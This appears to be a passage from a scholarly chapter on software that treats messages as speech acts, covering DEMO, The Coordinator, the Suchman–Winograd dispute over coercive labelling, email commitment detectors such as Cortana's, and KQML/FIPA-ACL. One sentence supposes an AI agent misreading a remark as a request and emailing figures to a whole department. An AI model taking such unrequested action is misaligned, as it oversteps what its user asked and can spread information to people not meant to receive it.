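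Dietz pays more attention than the earlier designers to acts that people perform without words. A baker who puts bread on the counter has stated that the order is ready, and may have promised it earlier without giving any sign. Dietz holds that a tacit promise counts as much as a spoken one, and that people notice this when something goes wrong. His approach recognizes acts that nobody announces, but an analyst then has to decide which conduct counts as which act.

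Dietz's main example is the car maker Ford. Its accounts department used to compare each purchase order with a receiving document and the supplier's invoice, and spent most of its time on mismatches. Ford then abolished the invoice. The purchasing department entered orders in a database, and a clerk at the receiving dock checked arriving goods against it and either accepted them or sent them back. On Dietz's analysis, delivering the goods now counted as requesting payment, and accepting them counted as promising to pay. The clerk was therefore making promises for the accounts department, an authority that a diagram of the document flow would not have shown. Dietz recommends that the departments meet regularly to discuss how they handle such commitments.

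Dietz claimed in 2006 that every transaction in every kind of organisation follows some path through DEMO's complete pattern, which includes refusals and cancellations. A report from the field has since persuaded Dietz and Mulder (2024) to let people take back a refusal to do the work or a rejection of the result, an option they had been confident was unnecessary. If Ben declines on Monday and the figures unexpectedly arrive on Tuesday, he can now withdraw his "no", whereas in The Coordinator the request would have been closed. The person who made the request can also revoke her acceptance from any state (Guerreiro and Dietz, 2024), so Ana could reopen the question of the totals on Monday. This addresses part of Pangaro's objection.

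DEMO has remained a specialist's method. Dumay noted in *Demo or Practice* that it was outside the mainstream of systems development, and surveyed people who knew it about twelve years after it appeared, receiving 50 usable replies. Nineteen people then joined a workshop and listed 67 projects. They had combined DEMO with other methods in 41 of them. The participants did not generally question DEMO's concepts, but they wanted theoretically sound ways to combine it with established standards. They were already interested in DEMO, though, and the DEMO Center of Expertise partly funded the research. Guerreiro and Dietz now offer DEMO's patterns as building blocks for diagrams in BPMN, the standard notation for business processes, because such diagrams normally omit many of the steps that DEMO distinguishes.

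### What became of the product

Action Technologies sold The Coordinator to a company called Da Vinci and kept developing ActionWorkflow. A later version, ActionWorks Metro 5, ran on the web. Gilbane, which covers the content-management industry, reported that Metro 5 was linked with electronic forms for anything from staff benefits enrollment to international purchase orders.

According to RPX's *New campaign launched after business process software patents change hands*, four of Action Technologies' patents passed to Guidewire Software, which asserted them against Accenture. The patents returned to Action Technologies in 2011 and went in 2012 to a firm called Worqflow, which sued two more companies within a year. Courts dismissed both cases, and the patents changed hands again.

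Business process researchers have meanwhile turned to language-model agents. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) proposes that agents coordinate by conversation, in natural language or formal protocols, and that these conversations start work and even change the process. Each agent would act on its own view of the process, so according to the paper, agents may need a way to reach consensus. ActionWorkflow avoided much of this problem by having an analyst draw one map for everybody, which was possible because the process changed slowly.

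## Was explicit labelling coercive? The dispute between Suchman and Winograd

The Coordinator and ActionWorkflow both required somebody to decide in advance what a message or a step counted as. Critics made two objections to this, which are easy to confuse because both end in a charge of coercion. The brittleness argument is that nobody can reliably label an utterance before others have responded to it, so software built on such labels pushes people into a script. The coercion argument is that designers and managers choose the labels and can use the resulting record to discipline everyone else. Either objection could hold without the other, since managers can discipline people using accurate labels, and a wrong label may do no harm.

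### The brittleness argument

John Bowers and John Churcher, who worked on a more flexible message system called COSMOS, made the brittleness argument at a conference in 1988. Suchman quotes their warning that designers who ignore the "radical indeterminacy" of conversation end up "unwittingly coercing their users". The argument has four steps:

1. What an utterance does depends partly on how other people respond to it.
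2. A label that the speaker fixes in advance will therefore sometimes misdescribe it.
3. Software that uses the label to work out what may happen next will then offer people the wrong moves.
4. People who rely on the software have to fit their conversation to its script, even if nobody meant to make them.

Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies recordings of talk turn by turn, supports the opening step. In *Presequences and Indirection*, the sociologist Schegloff (1988) examined a family's conversation as they sat down to dinner. The mother says that she wants to talk about where she is going that night, and her son Russ says he already knows. She then asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" On a standard speech-act analysis, she is either literally asking whether Russ knows or, more naturally, indirectly requesting the names.

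Russ answers "Who", which fits neither reading. He thinks his mother is about to announce some news and is prompting her to go on. When she says "I don't know", he realises that she was asking him, and he names two women and adds some teachers and counsellors, so he had a good idea of the answer all along. Schegloff values misunderstandings like this because the same listener interprets the same words twice in the same setting, which is about as close to a controlled experiment as ordinary talk allows. He found the same pattern in a phone call in which one friend asked another whether he knew where Leo was. The other said no, waited for the news, and then guessed that Leo was in Mexico.

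These two cases show that listeners can hear something the standard analysis leaves out, and can hear it first. They can't show how often this happens, because Schegloff chose them from a small collection of misunderstandings. They also don't fit well with the claim that a response settles what an utterance does, because Russ's mother had been asking a question from the start and his reply did not turn it into an announcement. The recordings better support the weaker claim that listeners work out what somebody is doing from what came before and what seems to be coming next, and that the two sides may need several turns to agree. A label would have helped in this case, because Russ would have given his mother the names at once if she had been able to mark her words "question".

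Labels do more damage when the speaker wants to leave the matter open. The linguist Stephen Levinson and others have studied "pre-requests", which people use to check whether a request would succeed before they make it. Suppose Ana writes to Ben, "Are the sales figures in yet?" If he answers "Yes, I'll send them over", he has treated her question as a request. If he answers "Not until Friday", she can drop the subject without having made a request or been refused. When she writes the message, she may not know whether it will turn out to be a request.

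The Coordinator would have made her choose a label. If she had picked "Request", the program would probably have recorded Ben's "Not until Friday" as a refusal or a counter-offer. Under "Free-form", it would not have recorded his promise to send the figures unless he had stopped to open an offer of his own.

A longer menu would not have solved the problem. Schegloff accepts that speech act theory could add a category such as "pre-announcement", but says that it would still take the single utterance as its unit. In *To Searle on Conversation*, a published letter, he compares this to treating context as a penthouse added once the rest of the building is up, rather than as the ground on which people build. In software, a "pre-request" button would also defeat its own purpose, because telling Ben that a request may be coming amounts to making it.

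A message can also become a promise after it is sent. Suppose Ben writes on Monday, "The figures usually arrive on Tuesday, so you'd probably have the report by Thursday." This is a forecast, so "Free-form" is the right label. Ana replies, "Great, then I'll tell the consultants we don't need theirs," and Ben sends back a thumbs-up. Most people would now say that he has promised her the report, or come very close to it, though his original message has not changed. If he had not replied, the case would be less clear. On Owens's account of promising, Ana's reliance alone might oblige Ben only to warn her if the report would be late. Either way, a program that had filed Monday's message as free-form would not list the report among Ben's promises.

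Ana could repair the record by sending a labelled request for Thursday, which Ben would then have to accept or decline. The designers would presumably have called this an improvement, since she would know Ben's answer before she turned the consultants away. The extra message seems worthwhile for a decision like that, but a nuisance for something minor, such as who will bring the biscuits.

Whether the labels misdescribe anything also depends on their purpose. Ljungberg and Holm (1996), in *Speech Acts On Trial*, reviewed the criticisms and pointed out that linguists observe conversations while software designers shape them. If everyone in an office knows that choosing "Promise" from a menu counts as promising, then Ben promises by choosing it, much as he would by signing a form. The label is then part of the act, so it is a mistake to criticise it as a poor description of something that already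 existed. Ljungberg and Holm add that this holds only if people use the system as intended.

They also report a finding from conversation analysis that people usually answer a request by complying or refusing, without promising anything in between. If you ask somebody to close the window, they just close it. The Coordinator allowed for this, because Ben could answer a new request with "Report-completion". The finding is therefore a better objection to any system that makes people promise before they act than to the conversation for action.

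The last step of the argument is that the software pushes people into a script. Winograd describes the conversation for action, a network of options, as a space in which people can move. Schegloff had no objection to options as such. When Searle denied that Schegloff's turn-taking rules were rules at all, Schegloff replied that shoppers who may pay by cash, cheque or credit card are still following rules. But the turn-taking rules settle who may speak next, and people apply them afresh each time a speaker reaches a possible stopping point, whereas the conversation for action lays out in advance every permitted route from the request to its close. Ljungberg and Holm place office procedures on a scale that runs from free conversation to ceremonies such as weddings, where almost every word is fixed, and think the conversation for action can handle only the stricter end.

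How coercive a script is depends on how easily people can stop following it. Users of The Coordinator could send everything as free-form, and field reports suggest that many ignored the features they disliked. The brittleness argument therefore shows that the program's records would often be incomplete, but it is much weaker evidence of coercion. The argument is stronger against ActionWorkflow, where the map fixed the order of events and, as Ljungberg and Holm put it, everything people did was supposed to start with a request from somebody else. Even there, an office could change the map fairly easily.

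### The coercion argument

Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She reported the brittleness argument with approval, but her main charge would stand even if every label were accurate. She argued that software built on speech act theory "carries with it an agenda of discipline and control". Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The categories come from designers, and from the managers who hire them, and not from the people who have to use them.
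2. The designers present the categories as universal, which makes them look neutral.
3. Labelling leaves a record that people can use to call one another to account.
4. The system therefore disciplines the people who use it.

To show that categories can be a means of control, Suchman drew on a 1966 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about teenagers and their cars. Adults classed these young people as "teenagers", but some of the teenagers created their own category, "hotrodder", and decided who belonged to it and how members should behave. Sacks called this category revolutionary because it let them define themselves instead of being defined by adults.

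Suchman borrowed an example from the philosopher Michel Foucault. In the seventeenth century people recognised a soldier by his natural bearing, but in the eighteenth armies began to make men into soldiers through drill, which controlled how they moved as well as what they did. Suchman thought The Coordinator trained people's intentions in a similar way, by making them state each one in an approved form.

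The comparison with soldiers is a stretch, since users could mark a message "Free-form" to avoid the categories, while a recruit can't opt out of drill. The comparison with hotrodders is more relevant, because nobody in an office had asked for "Commit-to-commit" and the designers had derived their menu from a theory. They described its categories as "simple, universal distinctions". Suchman replied that a simple category can cover something that isn't simple. She compared the approach to a system of painting that trained artists to follow a "simple" scheme of primary colours. Flores and colleagues had acknowledged that any set of distinctions makes some observations possible and prevents others, but this left open whose observations a company would lose, which was Suchman's concern.

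Suchman called systems like The Coordinator "technologies of accountability" and compared their records to a bookkeeper's ledger of accounts paid and outstanding. Such a record need not favour managers. She writes that members of an organisation can use it to call each other to account. Ben, for example, could use it to show that Ana had moved the deadline twice, though he might not dare to if Ana were his manager.

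Suchman also noticed that the designers offered The Coordinator as a cure for confusion, yet said it worked best where people already knew their position and authority. She concluded that it was a tool for reproducing an established social order. That doesn't quite follow, because a tool can depend on a stable office without helping to keep it stable, just as a shared calendar works best where people know whose meetings they have to attend.

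### Winograd's reply

Winograd answered in 1994, when the journal Computer Supported Cooperative Work published a revised version of Suchman's paper. He complained that she had written a drama in which managers and their accomplices, the consultants and computer scientists, oppressed innocent workers. He also made two serious arguments.

One of Winograd's arguments was that the categories are a tool. He denied that any theory could fully account for human action, and said that he and Flores had asked how to "augment people's capacity to act". Suchman had objected that once somebody reduces a conversation to circles and arrows, people can no longer describe it in other terms. Winograd compared this to saying that once Rudolf Laban had invented a notation for dance, nobody could study dance in any other way. Programmers need explicit categories because the programs they know how to write can't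 work with anything else. Civil engineers likewise need categories of building material, and they can use them without claiming to explain architecture.

This is a good answer to the charge that the categories leave things out, since every tool does. It is less effective against the brittleness argument, because users of The Coordinator had to choose a label before they could write a new message, while dancers don't have to choose a symbol from Laban's notation before each step.

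Winograd's other argument takes up Suchman's comparison with a ledger. His grandfather ran a small business early in the twentieth century. He paid for goods out of his pocket and put customers' money back into it, which worked with an employee or two. As the business grew, he needed systematic records, partly because the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of the year. Standard accounts also let strangers deal with one another. If every firm, or every clerk, invented a different method, nobody could compare their books. Winograd argued that explicit requests and promises serve the same purpose in large organisations, whose members can't sort everything out face to face. He took the need for standard procedures as given and asked how to impose them appropriately.

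The bookkeeping analogy exposes a gap in the coercion argument. A clerk uses categories that somebody else devised and the profession treats as generally valid, and produces a record that others can use to hold people to account. Few would conclude from this alone that bookkeeping oppresses clerks. So explicit labelling is not coercive just because somebody else devised the categories, designers present them as generally valid and using them leaves such a record. It must also matter how people in an office use that record.

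The analogy has weaknesses too. Two bookkeepers who disagree about a payment can check the bank statement, but if Ana and Ben disagree about what would have satisfied her request, there may be nothing comparable to check. Winograd also mentions that his grandfather grew more wary of people pocketing money once he had employees. So even in this example an owner has a reason to monitor his staff, and a record of promises would probably sometimes serve the same purpose.

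Winograd went on to grant Suchman three points:

- Explicit records of intentions and commitments suit some situations better than others. He cited the contrast between engineering change orders and a research laboratory.
- Designers can represent people's work successfully only if those people take part. He said that Action Technologies now sold a graphical tool meant to let them do so without technical knowledge.
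- It is a dangerous kind of blindness to believe that any representation captures what a situation means to the people in it. A bookkeeper who thinks a spreadsheet has solved every accounting problem, because it never gets the sums wrong, makes this mistake.

The concession about taking part matters most for the coercion argument because it concerns who makes the categories, but it answers that argument only partly. Staff who helped to draw an ActionWorkflow map could say who asked whom for what, and in what order, but the map still consisted of loops with a customer, a performer and four phases. It could not show work that a team saw as done together, with nobody in particular as the customer. Ljungberg and Holm give the example of a student and a supervisor. Either could be called the customer and the other the performer, but we would learn little from these labels about what they do.

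### Who chooses the categories, and for whom

*Computer Supported Cooperative Work* (1995) then published twelve commentaries on the exchange, followed by a response from Suchman. The sociologist Michael Lynch made perhaps the most useful distinction. *Speech Acts and Voices* (Suchman, 1995) summarises him as saying that the designers claimed both that The Coordinator brought out a structure already implicit in what people do and that it supplied a structure to which people should be held. Recordings like Schegloff's could count against the first claim, because it is about how conversation works. The second is a proposal, which the designers have to defend by its results.

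Winograd relied on both sides of Lynch's distinction. He insisted that the categories were a practical tool, but in the same article he said that requests, commitments and declarations of completion are implicit whenever people coordinate their actions. If they were, labelling would change little, because it would only make visible what was already there. But if the categories are a tool, labelling changes how people work, and somebody should find out for whom it works better. Lynch's distinction rightly puts the burden of proof on the people introducing the system.

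Suchman's response is narrower than her first paper and harder to answer. She had already softened some of her language for the journal in 1994, changing her claim that systems of categories are "used to discipline" people and activities to say that they are "used to organize" them, which Winograd would hardly have disputed. By 1995 she argued that the politics lay in who defines the categories and who gets categorised. She accepted that categories can be useful and that a managerial point of view is not oppressive in itself. She objected to presenting that point of view as if it belonged to nobody in particular, because other people's concerns then disappear from the discussion.

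Suchman also applied this to the word "discipline", which the commentator David Bogen had called ambiguous. An army imposes discipline on recruits, but a profession or a group of hotrodders can work out its own. For Suchman, the difference was whether the discipline came from outside the group or from within it. By this test, bookkeeping could count as internal for an accountant but imposed for a shopkeeper facing a tax inspection.

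Another commentator, Dave Randall, doubted that categories have political force of their own. Suchman's first paper had mentioned missionaries who banned native names and gave people Christian ones, and Randall asked whether it was the new names or the ban that had cut later generations off from their past. She answered "Both", and added that she was undecided about how far an artefact's design structures what people do with it. Her answer is plausible for the missionaries, but Randall's question is worth asking about The Coordinator. A menu with "Promise" on it is less coercive in an office where people may ignore it than in one where the manager ignores any unlabelled message.

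Bill Curtis argued that people would judge coordination software mainly by its performance, not its politics. Suchman replied that somebody has to decide what counts as good performance, and that people in an organisation do not all want the same thing. If The Coordinator halved the time Ana waited for reports by making it awkward for Ben to refuse, she would call it effective and he might not. But Curtis had also said that if people make commitments in a process that lacks integrity, making those commitments explicit will not fix the process. This is close to Suchman's worry. A record of promises that people could not refuse to make would be clear, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of what they had agreed to.

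The most damaging criticism concerned Suchman's evidence. Richard Harper said that she had missed an opportunity to study The Coordinator in use. She acknowledged that her critique rested "clearly and unequivocally" on specific texts, although much of her earlier work had examined technology in use. She argued that what designers say about their products is open to criticism too. That is fair, and the texts support her claims about how the designers presented their categories, but they cannot show that anybody in an office felt disciplined. Suchman agreed with another commentator, Wanda Orlikowski, that finding out whom a set of categories helps or constrains requires looking at the categories, the setting and the people involved.

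### The missing evidence

To test the brittleness argument, a researcher could have asked the sender and recipient of each of a few hundred labelled messages, separately, what they thought the message had done, once on the day and again after the deadline. A comparison with ordinary email would have shown whether labels reduced misunderstanding or only moved it. Given the dinner-table case, labels might well have worked better than ordinary email for plain questions and requests. They would probably have worked less well for tentative enquiries, and the researcher would also have had to look for enquiries that people had stopped making or had moved to the telephone.

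The coercion argument needs evidence of how the system was used. The designers supplied the categories and called them universal, and Winograd embraced the comparison with a ledger. But it is unclear whether the system then disciplined anyone, because neither he nor Suchman reported who could read the record, whether managers used it in appraisals, or whether junior staff ever cited it against their seniors.

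How often junior staff declined requests would have been especially useful evidence. Suppose one department had used labels chosen by its own staff, with each record visible only to the two parties, while a similar department had been given ready-made labels and a manager who could read everything. If junior staff had declined requests about equally often in both, and about as often as before, Suchman's charge of coercion would have looked weak. If refusals had dropped only in the department with ready-made labels, she would have had a good case, even if that department had also finished more of its work on time.

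Ljungberg and Holm asked whether the approach was supposed to be managerial because of the act of categorising, these particular categories, the fixed order of moves, or the way companies used the products. They thought all of these played some part. The comparison between departments changes both the origin of the labels and who can see the record, so a further trial would have to separate them. If visibility caused most of the harm, a company could keep the labels and restrict who reads the record. Restricting access would not help if the fixed order of moves was to blame, and the company would have to let people skip or rearrange the steps.

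## Software that detects requests and promises in ordinary messages

Users of The Coordinator had to label their messages because the program did not interpret them. Software can instead let people write as they like and use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out the requests and promises. When Ben writes "I'll send it by Thursday" in an email about a report, the software adds the report to a list.

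*Learning to Classify Email into "Speech Acts"* (Cohen, Carvalho and Mitchell, 2004) proposed automatic detection as a remedy for complaints that systems like The Coordinator were cumbersome. Automatic detection saves users the work of labelling messages. However, designers still choose the categories, which was Suchman's objection, and a message can now get a label that its writer never sees.

### Learning from labelled email

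Such a classifier learns from messages that people have labelled, so researchers first need people who agree on the labels. Cohen and colleagues used 1,357 emails. Most came from three teams of business students running simulated companies, and the rest came from a four-day exercise in which six people played office roles. Two annotators independently labelled one team's messages.

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, (A − R)/(1 − R), where A is how often two annotators agree and R is how often they would agree if they labelled at random with the same frequencies. Correcting for chance matters because promises are rare. Two people who each marked a random 15% of messages as promises would agree about three quarters of the time. Kappa was 0.81 for requests and 0.72 for commitments, which is good, but the annotators still disagreed on a fair number of messages.

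The classifiers did much worse than that might suggest, with a best F1 score of 0.69 for requests and only 0.47 for commitments. F1, a common measure for classifiers, combines precision (the share of flagged messages that contain the act) with recall (the share of real cases that the program finds). Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because a program that never found a commitment would still have classified about 85% of these emails correctly. The useful clues were mostly pairs of common words, such as "will you" and "I will".

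*Detecting Emails Containing Requests for Action* (Lampert, Dale and Paris, 2010) tested a classifier on office email from the energy company Enron. Three annotators read 664 messages, and their agreement on which ones contained a request had a kappa of 0.681. About half the messages did, so guessing would have been right about 52% of the time. The classifier was right about 72% of the time at first, and 84% once the researchers added software that skipped signatures, quoted replies and other text the sender had not written for that message.

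However, Lampert and colleagues trained and tested the classifier only on the 505 messages about which all three annotators agreed, so its 84% score applies to the clearer cases. Excluding the other messages is a reasonable way to keep noise out of the training data, but it removes nearly a quarter of the total, including the messages Ana and Ben would be most likely to argue about.

Some disagreement comes from loose definitions. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared its promise detector with an older dataset's "commissive" label and found a kappa of only 0.10, because the older label also covered things like accepting an offer. Two people who followed the paper's written protocol for judging agents' replies reached 0.94. Annotators can evidently agree very well when they share a definition of what counts, though Ana and Ben will not have read the protocol that supplies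 one.

In *Actionable Email Intent Modeling With Reparametrized RNNs*, Lin, Kang and colleagues labelled workplace emails by the action the recipient would take, rather than by speech act. They report good agreement between annotators. Such labels suit software that helps a recipient with the next step, but what the recipient is likely to do can differ from what they owe the sender.

### From one company to another

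Azarbonyad, Sim and White (2019), in *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email*, tested how well a classifier trained on one company's email works on another's. They used 65,398 sentences from Enron and 13,021 from a defunct technology company known to researchers as Avocado. Annotators saw each sentence highlighted in its email and judged whether it contained a specific action the sender was obliged to do. Their agreement was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

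The table gives F1 and AUC. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random commitment above a random sentence that isn't a commitment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the classifier was trained | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| On the same company's email | 0.78–0.81 | 0.86–0.88 |
| On the other company's email | 0.73–0.76 | 0.58–0.67 |
| On the other company's email, giving more weight to sentences that resemble the new company's | 0.77–0.81 | 0.71–0.74 |
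| On both companies' labelled email, with a neural network that learns to ignore which company a sentence came from | 0.81–0.83 | 0.72–0.79 |

The repairs brought F1 back to its old level but recovered only part of the loss in AUC. The last repair also needs people to label a few thousand sentences from the new company.

Vocabulary explains some of the loss, since Enron's staff wrote about gas and Houston. But the researchers also used a classifier to choose the Avocado sentences, so 34% of them were commitments, compared with 5% of the Enron sentences. A program trained on one set would predict too many or too few promises in the other. Cohen and colleagues found no consistent loss when they moved classifiers between two student teams, but those teams were taking the same course.

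### Cortana's suggested reminders

Microsoft built commitment detection into Cortana, the personal assistant in Windows 10. It announced a preview in *Cortana Gets Better at Helping You Manage Your Busy Schedule* (2016) and launched the feature in the United States in February 2017. After users consented and connected an email account, Cortana scanned their messages for things they had said they would do. It notified them before any deadline mentioned in a message and showed other suggestions on its home screen. Microsoft's *Cortana reminds you of the important stuff* (2017) invited people to try the feature by emailing themselves "I will send you the report by Friday".

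The reminders were suggestions to the person who had made the promise. Each linked to the original email, so that person could see why it had appeared and ignore it if it was wrong. Microsoft's researchers thought the tools could be improved. *Email overload* called the existing tools "pretty effective" but presented the 2019 study as an attempt to deal with bias in the available data.

Microsoft later added a daily "Briefing" email that listed pending requests and commitments. Microsoft's *Follow up on tasks* defined a "commitment" as something the user had promised, a "request" as something another person had asked of the user, and a "follow-up" as something the user had asked of somebody else. Microsoft paused the Briefing in January 2023 and retired the Cortana app for Windows that spring. Similar reminders continued in Viva Insights, an add-in for Outlook and Teams. Microsoft then told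 administrators in *Viva Insights* (2024) that the add-in's suggested tasks would no longer include commitments and requests from email and chat, starting in late February 2024.

Microsoft gave no reason in that notice, so the retirement is poor evidence about whether the detector worked or whether people wanted it. *End of support for Cortana* directs former users to Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant, which can draw on their email, chats, calendar and meetings.

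### Language models as labellers

A designer can now describe each category to a language model in one sentence, instead of training a classifier on thousands of examples. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) labelled conversations this way to try to predict when online discussions would turn hostile.

A language model can also use the surrounding conversation, which the 2019 classifier did not use. That should help it detect indirect speech acts. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) gives the example of "The ice is thin", which is a description on its own but a warning if children are about to walk on the ice.

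Context helps with meetings too, but many errors remain. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models take meeting notes. The team, from the meeting-software company Otter.ai, generated 570 hours of artificial meetings so that it would know exactly who had agreed to do what. From the audio of a single meeting, a system built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, assigned 48.5% of action items to the right person, and one built on Google's Gemini models assigned 6.9% correctly. When the systems also had emails, slides and samples of each speaker's voice, the figures rose to 69.0% and 63.0%.

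Many of these errors probably came from failing to identify the speaker rather than from misunderstanding a promise, but the effect on anyone who receives the notes is the same. If Carla agrees to find the sales figures and the notes assign the task to Ben, the software has missed her promise and recorded one that Ben didn't make. Email avoids this problem because each message names its sender.

Researchers have also used language models to label what other language models write. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents running on Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the rest of the crew. Google's Gemini then sorted 34,882 utterances from the agents' meetings into Searle's five classes. It labeled about 98% as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next",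 very few as promises, and none as declarations.

It would be unwise to conclude that agents hardly ever promise, because the labels are inconsistent. Two human coders agreed on 72% of a sample of 50 utterances, and Gemini agreed with people equally often. When Milkowski and Weninger ran Gemini three times on the full set, all three labels matched for 40.9% of utterances. They regard this as minor variation, because at least two runs agreed on nearly all the others. But if every run had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, all three would have matched at least 94% of the time, so at least one run must have found far fewer directives.

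The scheme also allowed only one label per utterance. An agent that writes "Let's all check Electrical next" is asking the others to go and more or less saying that it will go too. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem with "let's do lunch", and created a separate category, "propose", for messages that both ask and commit. In a game full of joint plans, a coder who has to choose one label will miss many of the promises.

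### Three messages

Better models will not settle every case, because careful readers disagree about some of them. Here are three that might come up in Ana and Ben's office.

Ben ends an email to Ana with "I'll let you know if anything changes." She may take it as a promise, while he may mean it as a polite way to sign off. "Let you know" was among the ten phrases most typical of commitments at Enron, so a classifier would probably flag it. If Ben didn't mean it as a promise, he gets an entry with no deadline that he may never be able to tick off. If the software misses a real promise and revised figures arrive on Wednesday, he gets no reminder to tell Ana, and she takes the old totals to the board. A private reminder is therefore worth adding here, even though it may clutter Ben's list.

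Suppose Ana writes to Carla, copying Ben, "Ben will send you the latest version if there have been any updates." Lampert and colleagues treat a very similar example as a conditional request to the person named, provided he is among the recipients. Carla may well read it as a promise, but on Searle's account nobody has promised anything, since Ana cannot promise Ben's action and Ben has not spoken. If the software lists a promise by Ben, Carla may wait for a file that he doesn't know he is supposed to send. If it finds nothing, Ben gets no prompt to reply. It would be more useful to list a request that Ben has yet to answer.

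Suppose Ana asks Ben for a report and he replies, "Sure, I should have time for it soon. Would Monday suit you?" Cohen and colleagues use a very similar reply to illustrate a future email assistant, which detects an "incoming commitment" and offers to send the writer a reminder on Monday. In The Coordinator, the message would have been a counter-offer. An entry reading "Ben, Monday" makes an open question look settled, and if Ana needs the report for a board meeting on Friday, she may not notice in time that she has to say no. If Monday does suit her and she answers "Perfect", Ben has now promised, but neither message contains the whole promise, and software that classifies one sentence at a time could easily miss it.

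### Labels the speaker doesn't know about

A detector's label describes a message Ben has already written, and that description can be false. When Ben picked "Promise" from The Coordinator's menu, he knew what the program would record. Ljungberg and Holm could defend such labels by arguing that choosing one was part of the act of promising, but that defence does not cover a detector, because Ben does not choose its labels.

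Detection gives people back some of the freedom to hint. Ana can write "It would be interesting to see the third-quarter figures some time" without choosing a category. But if Ben's software lists this as a request, he may spend a day on what she meant as an idle remark, and she won't know why. Ben's consent to the scanning of his mailbox doesn't solve this, because Ana may not have agreed to have her message scanned.

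How much a wrong label matters depends largely on who sees it. WashU's *Viva (Cortana)* notice told users at Washington University in St. Louis that only they could open their Briefing and that no human reviewed the mail used to produce it. But Lampert and colleagues cite a study of IBM by Denise Murray, who found that managers wanted to track the promises other people had made to them as well as their own.

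In the Enron results, the classifier had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.77. If those rates held for Ben, then for every 100 promises he made, the software would find about 77, miss about 23 and add about 19 that he never made. If the software only gives him private reminders, the 19 false ones are a nuisance he can dismiss. The 23 missed promises leave him no worse off than before, unless he has come to rely on the list.

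Suppose his manager can read the list, and Ben keeps nine promises in ten. About eight of the 77 real entries will end up overdue. The 19 false ones may well end up overdue too, because Ben never promised to do them. The manager would then see about 27 apparently broken promises, only eight of which Ben had made. A colleague who habitually writes "leave it with me" instead of "I'll do it" might look more reliable only because the software detects fewer of her promises.

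A company could reduce this risk by asking Ben to confirm each entry before anybody else sees it, and by showing him the sentence it came from. The assistant that Cohen and colleagues imagined asks its user whether to add a commitment to his to-do list, but it doesn't ask the colleague whose incoming message it has labelled. Confirming entries brings back some of the work of labelling, though only for messages the software flags, and it doesn't catch the promises the software misses.

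Mistaking an ordinary message for a request can do more harm with AI agents than with people, because an agent may act on it. Ben can ignore a mistaken reminder about the third-quarter figures, but an agent might compile them and email them to the whole department. There is less need to guess what an agent means by its own messages, because it can label each one as it writes, a job that Cohen and colleagues wanted to spare people because it is tedious.

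## KQML and FIPA-ACL: speech acts defined by what an agent believes and intends

In the early 1990s, long before language models could write messages, American researchers designed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), in which every message began with the name of a speech act. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), later produced a stricter successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL), which defined each act by what the sender believes and intends.

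### Why programs needed labels

KQML was meant to let programs work together even though their makers had never planned for it. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes an experiment in military transport planning that linked four existing programs that previously could not communicate with each other: a planner, a scheduler, a knowledge base and a program that reasoned from past cases.

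If one such program receives only the expression "price of IBM, 14", the message could be a statement that the price is 14, a question about whether it is, or an instruction to enter 14 in a database. In Searle's terms, the content is the same in all three cases but the force differs. One author's programs can rely on a private convention about which is meant, but programs by different authors need a shared one. KQML put the name of the act at the front of the message, in a label called a "performative", a word borrowed from Austin.

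Finin, Labrou and Mayfield (1995), in *KQML as an agent communication language*, give the example of a program named joe that asks a server for IBM's share price:

| Part of the message | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | ask-one | marks the message as a question that needs one answer |
| sender | joe | names the program that is asking |
| receiver | stock-server | names the program that should answer |
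| content | (PRICE IBM ?price) | gives the question, with a blank to fill in |
| language | LPROLOG | names the language of the content |
| ontology | NYSE-TICKS | names the vocabulary that fixes what "PRICE" and "IBM" mean |
| reply-with | ibm-stock | supplies a tag for the answer to quote |

The server replies with the performative "tell", the content (PRICE IBM 14) and the tag. Programs that pass messages along never need to read the content, much as The Coordinator tracked labels and ignored the text.

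KQML reserved about two dozen performatives for acts such as asking, telling, subscribing to updates and advertising services, but none for promising. Developers could add others if they agreed on what the new ones meant. Even the reserved performatives were defined only in English, and Finin and colleagues called their semantics "still an open issue". Different projects went on to use the same labels in different ways, creating dialects. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) lists the lack of formal definitions among the obstacles to large-scale use.

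### FIPA's definitions

FIPA (2002) tried to prevent such drift by defining 22 acts in logic.

| Purpose | Acts |
|---|---|
| Giving information | inform, inform-if, inform-ref, confirm, disconfirm |
| Asking for information | query-if, query-ref, subscribe |
| Asking for action, or ceasing to | request, request-when, request-whenever, cancel |
| Answering a request | agree, refuse |
| Negotiating | cfp (call for proposals), propose, accept-proposal, reject-proposal |
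| Reporting trouble | failure, not-understood |
| Passing messages on | proxy, propagate |

FIPA treated inform, confirm, disconfirm and request as primitive and built its other speech acts from them. A yes-or-no question, for example, is a request that the other agent inform the sender whether something is true.

Each definition has "feasibility preconditions", which must hold before an agent performs the act, and a "rational effect", which the sender is trying to bring about. In the formulas, i is the sender and j is the receiver. Bᵢφ means that i believes φ, Iᵢφ means that i intends to bring φ about, and Done(a) means that action a has just taken place.

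| | Inform | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Act | ⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩ | ⟨i, request(j, a)⟩ |
| Feasibility preconditions | Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ) | FP(a)[i\j] ∧ BᵢAgent(j, a) ∧ ¬BᵢIⱼDone(a) |
| Rational effect | Bⱼφ | Done(a) |

To inform Ben that the figures are in, Ana must believe that they are. She must also not believe that Ben already has a firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif) view on whether they are in. She aims to get Ben to believe it too.

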